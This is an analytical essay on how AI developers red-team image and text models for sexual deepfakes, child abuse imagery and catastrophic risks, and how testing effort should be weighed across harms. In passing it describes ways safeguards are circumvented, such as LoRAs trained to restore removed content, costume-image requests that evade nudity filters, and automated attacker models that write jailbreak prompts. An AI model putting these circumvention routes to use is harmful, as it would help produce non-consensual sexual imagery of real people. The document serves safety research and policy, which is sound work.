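Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system cause harm in order to find and fix its weaknesses. Testing whether a system will produce child sexual abuse material can be a crime if the test succeeds. In the United States, producing or possessing such images is a federal offence, and developers have had no general exemption for safety testing.

Developers can work around this by testing separately whether a model makes sexual pictures of adults and whether it makes ordinary pictures of children. A model that does both may be able to combine them. This method cannot show how well a safeguard against the combination works, since nobody tries to get past the safeguard.

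The British government announced in November 2025 that it would change the law to let authorised testers check whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse images. The testers could include AI developers and child protection groups such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes these images. The government said testers would also be able to check protections against sexual deepfakes of adults. This permission helps only when the developer cooperates or the model's files are public.

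Adult sexual deepfakes pose a different problem for testers, because using a photograph of someone who hasn't consented would create another victim. Testers therefore need people who consent or synthetic faces. Neither is a good way to check whether a filter recognises celebrities, who are common targets on several of the platforms described earlier.

Ding and Suresh point out that measures for protecting children often don't work for adults. A developer can compare its training data with police databases of known child abuse images. No similar database covers adults, because an ordinary sexual photograph of an adult doesn't show whether the person consented.

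### Models that no company can watch

A company's monitoring ends once someone downloads an open-weight model, and the developer cannot add a new filter to that copy.

Ding and Suresh examined 2024 guidance on AI-made content from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. The agency recommends blocking certain words and testing models with hostile prompts. Blocking words may not stop a nudify app, because customers can upload a photograph without writing a prompt. The app's developer would also learn nothing from testing it with hostile prompts, because the app is meant to undress people.

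Developers of open-weight models can still act before release. In 2025 Black Forest Labs, the company behind Flux, released an open-weight image editor called FLUX.1 Kontext. Its model card describes removing sexual content from the training data, further training to stop the model making child abuse material and sexual deepfakes, and outside testing. Such measures make the unmodified model harder to abuse, but users can add a LoRA trained on the kind of content the developer left out. Ding and colleagues cite research showing that models can produce child abuse material even after developers have filtered the training data.

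A more demanding test would try to remove the safeguards as an offender would. OpenAI did this for biological and cyber risks before releasing its open-weight text models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and found that this version did not reach its High threshold. The maker of an image model could similarly train a LoRA on photographs of a consenting volunteer and measure how much work it takes to produce a nude. The result would indicate how much the developer's safeguards slow down someone willing to modify the model.

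### Who does the testing

Anthropic ran most tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 internally. It also hires outside evaluators and pays workers through data platforms to try to provoke bad behaviour from its models. OpenAI used internal red-teamers to look for new risks in Sora 2, and it also has a network of outside red-teamers.

Software does a growing part of this work. OpenAI's attacker model, GPT-Red, writes prompts to get past other models' refusals. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist one attacker, OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training. Automated attackers can find new wordings very quickly, but people still decide which harms the attackers should pursue and what counts as a failure.

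Some evidence suggests that a tester's background affects that last judgement. In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues had people try to make a language model produce hateful or stereotyped content about particular groups. Among the people who rated the conversations, those who belonged to the group under attack were more likely than the others to conclude that the model had broken its rules.

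The study suggests that a company with few women among its raters could underestimate how many pictures are degrading, particularly when they contain no nudity. It does not show that women would find more ways to make an image model produce sexual deepfakes, because it concerned text and its clearest result was about judging attacks rather than inventing them.

Testers' knowledge of how offenders work may matter as much as their demographic background. A tester who had read the requests on X would know to attach a picture of a costume instead of asking for nudity. SecureBio's staff bring similar expertise in biology to their tests. For sexual deepfakes, the specialists would include victims' advocates, content moderators and researchers who study these forums.

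## Should testing effort follow the distribution of harm?

AI companies have release thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks but have published none for sexual deepfakes, fraud or harassment, which already have many victims. One response is that testing should move towards the abuses that are happening now. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Testing exists to prevent harm.
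2. Much of the harm that people now do with generative AI falls on identifiable groups.
3. Developers test less for those harms than for others.
4. Developers should therefore move testing effort towards them.

### Who holds each premise

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper based partly on interviews with experts and companies, treats red-teaming as a way to find harms that a company must then act on. It also mentions developers' commercial motive of proving to customers that their models are safe, but a test can do that without preventing any harm.

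Ding and colleagues describe sexual deepfakes as falling disproportionately on women and girls. Other abuses have different victims, such as older people in fraud and boys in financial sextortion. A company that allocated testing effort by reported losses would focus on investment fraud and almost ignore sexual deepfakes.

Some evidence suggests that developers neglect these harms, but it is not conclusive. Reuel and colleagues scored developers' and outsiders' reports on social harms from 0 to 3 for detail. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64. But the researchers found the outsiders' reports by searching for evaluations of each harm, so those reports were bound to score higher. The study also left out tests of biological risk, so its scores cannot show that developers test less for social harms than for weapons.

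In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) read the technical reports for ten popular families of open-weight video models. The reports for only one family described testing for sexual content, though the developers of another said by email that they had done some. No developers reported testing a model after retraining it to make such content, as an offender might.

Ding and Suresh want governance frameworks to name sexual deepfakes of adults as a high-risk harm. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues more broadly, calling existential risk speculative and demanding immediate governance of observable harms. Its examples are job losses, bias and concentrated computing power, so it supports the general idea of prioritizing observable harms more than any particular test.

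Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because another hour of testing may do little about a harm that is large and neglected.

### What an hour of testing is worth

A simple rule makes the missing step explicit:

value of an hour = N × s × f

N is the number of harmful events expected in a year without the extra hour of testing, s is the severity of each event, and f is the fraction of them that the hour prevents. The rule works only if s puts different harms on one scale, which requires moral judgement as much as measurement.

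The fraction f is the product of four things: the chance that the hour finds a weakness, the chance that the company fixes it, the share of the abuse that depends on that weakness, and the share of blocked users who give up instead of going elsewhere.

In a hypothetical example, harm A is a common abuse with 10,000 cases a year. Harm B is a catastrophe that has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would be as bad as a million cases of A. The expected harm from B is equivalent to 1,000 cases of A a year, a tenth of the expected harm from A.

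| | N | s | f | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A, mostly done with other companies' tools | 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Harm B | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Harm A, often done with this company's tool | 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

In both rows for harm A, an hour of testing has a 10% chance of finding a weakness, the company has a 50% chance of fixing it, and 40% of blocked users give up. The rows differ only in the share of the abuse that depends on the weakness, which is 0.05% in the top row and 5% in the bottom row. As a result, an hour on A is a tenth as valuable as an hour on B in the top row and ten times as valuable in the bottom row.

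The fraction also falls as testers keep working, because they find the easy weaknesses early. A company should therefore divide its testing time so that another hour would be worth about the same on each harm. The resulting split is unlikely to match the distribution of harm.

### Rare catastrophes

An unlikely event can have a higher expected harm than a common one if it is bad enough. A one in 1,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 100 million people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths a year. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses this kind of reasoning against a *Nature* editorial that dismissed existential risk from AI as purely hypothetical, and suggests caring about both short-term and long-term risks.

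*Humanity in the Age of AI* replies that none of the developments that would have to precede such a catastrophe has appeared. That reply dates from late 2025 and no longer holds up well, because OpenAI has since rated a model Critical for cybersecurity.

A better reply is that a high expected cost does not make testing effective. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test result is worth. If a model gives a harmful reply to a share p of prompts, the chance that it passes n independent prompts without a failure is

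(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on 1% of prompts, it takes 299 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. If it fails on 0.01%, it takes about 30,000. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so a clean result on it is good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against very rare ones.

This calculation weakens the case for weapons testing less than it may appear to. Kaur's p is the share of prompts that produce a harmful reply, not the chance of a disaster. Biological weapons attacks are rare mainly because few people attempt them, and a model without safeguards might help nearly every time someone asked. A short test can expose that weakness, as SecureBio's did with an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so an hour of testing for a rare catastrophe may be very worthwhile.

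The two kinds of harm also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways existing systems could raise existential risk from other sources.

### Few recorded cases

AI-assisted biological attacks may be rare because the safeguards work. If so, a company that moved its testers to more common abuses could allow the attacks it had been preventing. N in the formula is the number of events expected without the extra hour of testing, so past cases are a poor guide to N if the company also plans to cut existing work.

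A low count of sexual deepfakes from a model could also mean that its safeguards worked. OpenAI filtered the training data and the requests for its 2022 image model DALL-E 2, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it on a large scale to make sexual deepfakes of particular people.

Counting blocked requests would help, since a good safeguard reduces successes more than attempts. It would also help to know what offenders could do without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports rarely include such a baseline, for example what a motivated person could achieve with an ordinary web search.

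### Open-weight models

A company that runs a closed model cannot reduce abuse that people commit with models downloaded from other developers. Kamachee and colleagues searched three sexual discussion boards on Reddit for the names of the ten open-weight video models they studied. Two of the models, Wan 2.x and Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for 86% of the results. The boards cover AI-made sexual video in general, so the share for sexual deepfakes may differ.

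This is a good reason for some closed developers to spend their testing time elsewhere, but not for the makers of open-weight models, whose choices before release affect every copy.

Stability AI's image models are the best evidence for this. The company trained Stable Diffusion 1 on loosely filtered web data, filtered out adult content for version 2, and then appears to have included it again for the later SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for three explicit terms and got at least 179,345 results for version 1, 300,000 for SDXL and only 128 for version 2.

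Those totals exaggerate the effect of filtering, because version 2 was unpopular for non-sexual uses too. Civitai had roughly 75,000 non-sexual models based on version 1 but only about 900 based on version 2. The ratio of sexual to non-sexual models is a fairer measure. It was 0.49 for version 1, 0.20 for version 2 and 0.69 for SDXL. Filtering may therefore still have cut sexual use by more than half relative to other use, though other changes to the model could explain part of the drop.

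Testing a model can show whether filtering its training data worked. Alibaba reported filtering the training data for Wan 2.1, but the Wan models still became popular for making sexual video.

### Users who go elsewhere

If one service blocks a request, the user can try another. Deepfake activity on other sites did not fall after MrDeepFakes closed, and after Civitai banned models of real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 such models to Hugging Face, according to reporting that Kamachee and colleagues cite.

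Kamachee and colleagues reply that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people get around them. They cite piracy research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who gives up on a pirated film can buy a legal copy, but a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute. Still, many people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill, who seem more likely to give up than a committed hobbyist.

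Displacement therefore lowers f, but not to zero. In the invented example, an hour of testing for harm A could still be worth more than an hour for harm B, even though 60% of blocked users went elsewhere.

### Finding weaknesses or acting on them

By January 2026, images of women that Grok had undressed were publicly visible, so no red team was needed to discover the abuse. When an abuse is already known, an hour of moderation may prevent more harm than an hour of testing. Ding and colleagues identify 11 kinds of technology that support sexual deepfakes, including app stores, search engines and payment processors, and testing an image model does nothing about most of them.

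Finding a weakness also does not guarantee that a company will fix it. Experts told Ofcom that companies can struggle to add safeguards after a test and sometimes skip this step because they are eager to launch. Offenders might hold a long conversation to expose a weakness, but one expert said a company is less likely to act on such a weakness because ordinary users rarely go that far.

The main reply is that known abuses keep changing, so a filter based on last month's requests can miss this month's, as the costume requests on X suggest. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) argues that testers who work through a fixed list of harms cannot find any that are not on it, however thorough they are. Gaikwad found harmful replies to non-English prompts that English tests had missed.

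This objection changes the conclusion more than the other four. It does not weaken the case for spending more on present harms, but much of the money should go to monitoring, moderation and repairs. Testing should be used to find new methods and to check that the repairs work.

### Does it matter which group is harmed?

Suppose two abuses do the same total harm, but the victims of one are nearly all women and the victims of the other come equally from every group. Should a company put more testing effort into the first?

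A utilitarian would say no, because one person's good counts for no more than another's, as Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Concentration can still matter indirectly. If sexual deepfakes lead many women who are not targets to post less or avoid politics, that harm adds to the total, so a concentrated harm that seemed equal to a dispersed one is actually larger.

Prioritarians give more weight to people who are worse off, a view that Derek Parfit set out in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). It can be expressed by adding up the square roots of people's well-being. A 19-point fall from 100 then counts as a loss of 1 (from 10 to 9), while the same fall from 36 counts as a loss of about 1.9 (from 6 to 4.1). On this view, group membership has no weight of its own. A pensioner's loss of her only savings counts for more than a rich man's loss of the same amount, and harm to a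 frightened boy with nobody to turn to may count for more than harm to a famous actress with lawyers.

The equal-protection answer comes from the US Constitution, which forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. In *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976), Owen Fiss argued that this guarantee should rule out practices that worsen the position of a subordinate group. Fiss wrote mainly about Black Americans, but if the principle extends to women, abuse that drives women out of public life deserves more weight than the same number of injuries spread at random.

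The US Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), requiring proof that a legislature had chosen a policy because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. The Equal Protection Clause binds governments, not private companies, so it bears more directly on which tests a state requires than on which tests a company chooses.

In the formula, a fairness weight would multiply s. Giving harm A a weight of 2 in the top row of the table raises the value of an hour from 0.1 to 0.2, still well below the 1 for harm B. The weight would have to exceed 10 to reverse the ranking. Unless the values of an hour for two harms are close, a company will usually learn more about where to send its testers by estimating f than by deciding how large the fairness weight should be.

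### Does attention to catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The *Nature* editorial treated talk of doomsday as a distraction from present dangers. A House of Lords committee similarly warned policymakers not to let exaggerated fears of apocalypse distract them from nearer problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news items about either existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. They then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

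Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, which they rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, showed no such drop.

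The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about present harms. They do not show what years of coverage might do. They also provide little evidence about companies, because a tester's hour spent on one harm cannot be spent on another, whereas a person can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

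The limited evidence on budgets suggests that companies respond mostly to commercial and legal pressure. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others said that sensitive content gets a lot of attention because it can embarrass a company. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds strong concern about immediate harms to their brand in companies' recent communications.

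Laws such as California's SB 53 could still crowd out testing for other harms, because they give a busy company a reason to put tests for catastrophic risks first. But budgets can also grow, and a team hired to test for weapons may later test for fraud. Settling the question would require figures for the hours companies spent testing for each harm before and after such laws took effect. Ofcom found in 2024 that no company disclosed even the full cost of a red-teaming exercise.

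### Proposals and their costs

Ofcom suggests that companies study past incidents and consult civil society groups before they write test prompts. For GPT-4, OpenAI invited 50 outside experts for 10 to 40 hours each, at a reported rate of about $100 an hour. Their fees would come to between $50,000 and $200,000, before staff and computing costs. The work also exposes testers to distressing material, and some of the best-informed testers may be victims themselves.

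Specialists can be worth their higher fees. Kaur gives the example of an expert who would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If an unsafe model fails one fixed prompt in 1,000 and a safe model fails one in 2,000, then a single unsuccessful attempt by that expert is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure. The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative, and a company would have to measure its own testers' success rate on a model it knew to be unsafe.

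Gaikwad wants evaluators whose circumstances differ from the developers', and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) proposes red-teaming by the public. Snap tried something similar by paying outside hackers for each weakness they found in its AI features. Many of the hackers knew little about AI but got past the filters through creativity and persistence. This fits the view in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. But a public contest to make sexual deepfakes could teach the methods to people who want to use them.

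Kaur also considers collecting real abusive requests more urgent than building larger sets of invented prompts. Testers could use the collection to check whether their prompts resemble what offenders type. It would be hard to share because many of the requests contain a victim's name or photograph, and it would leave out abuse on private computers.

For open-weight models, Kamachee and colleagues recommend testing them after deliberately retraining them, and releasing them in stages so the developer can see how people use a model before publishing its files. They acknowledge that staged release is harder for small companies and academics. The law could add pressure, since the Arkansas attorney general can sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer had no reasonable safeguards.

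Better monitoring after release has a different drawback. A company that publishes how many abusive requests it received, and what kinds of people they targeted, invites criticism that a competitor can avoid by publishing nothing. Reuel and colleagues propose standard reporting forms and legal protection for companies that report in good faith. That protection would have to be narrow, or a company could use an honest report of its failures to block legal claims by the people they harmed.
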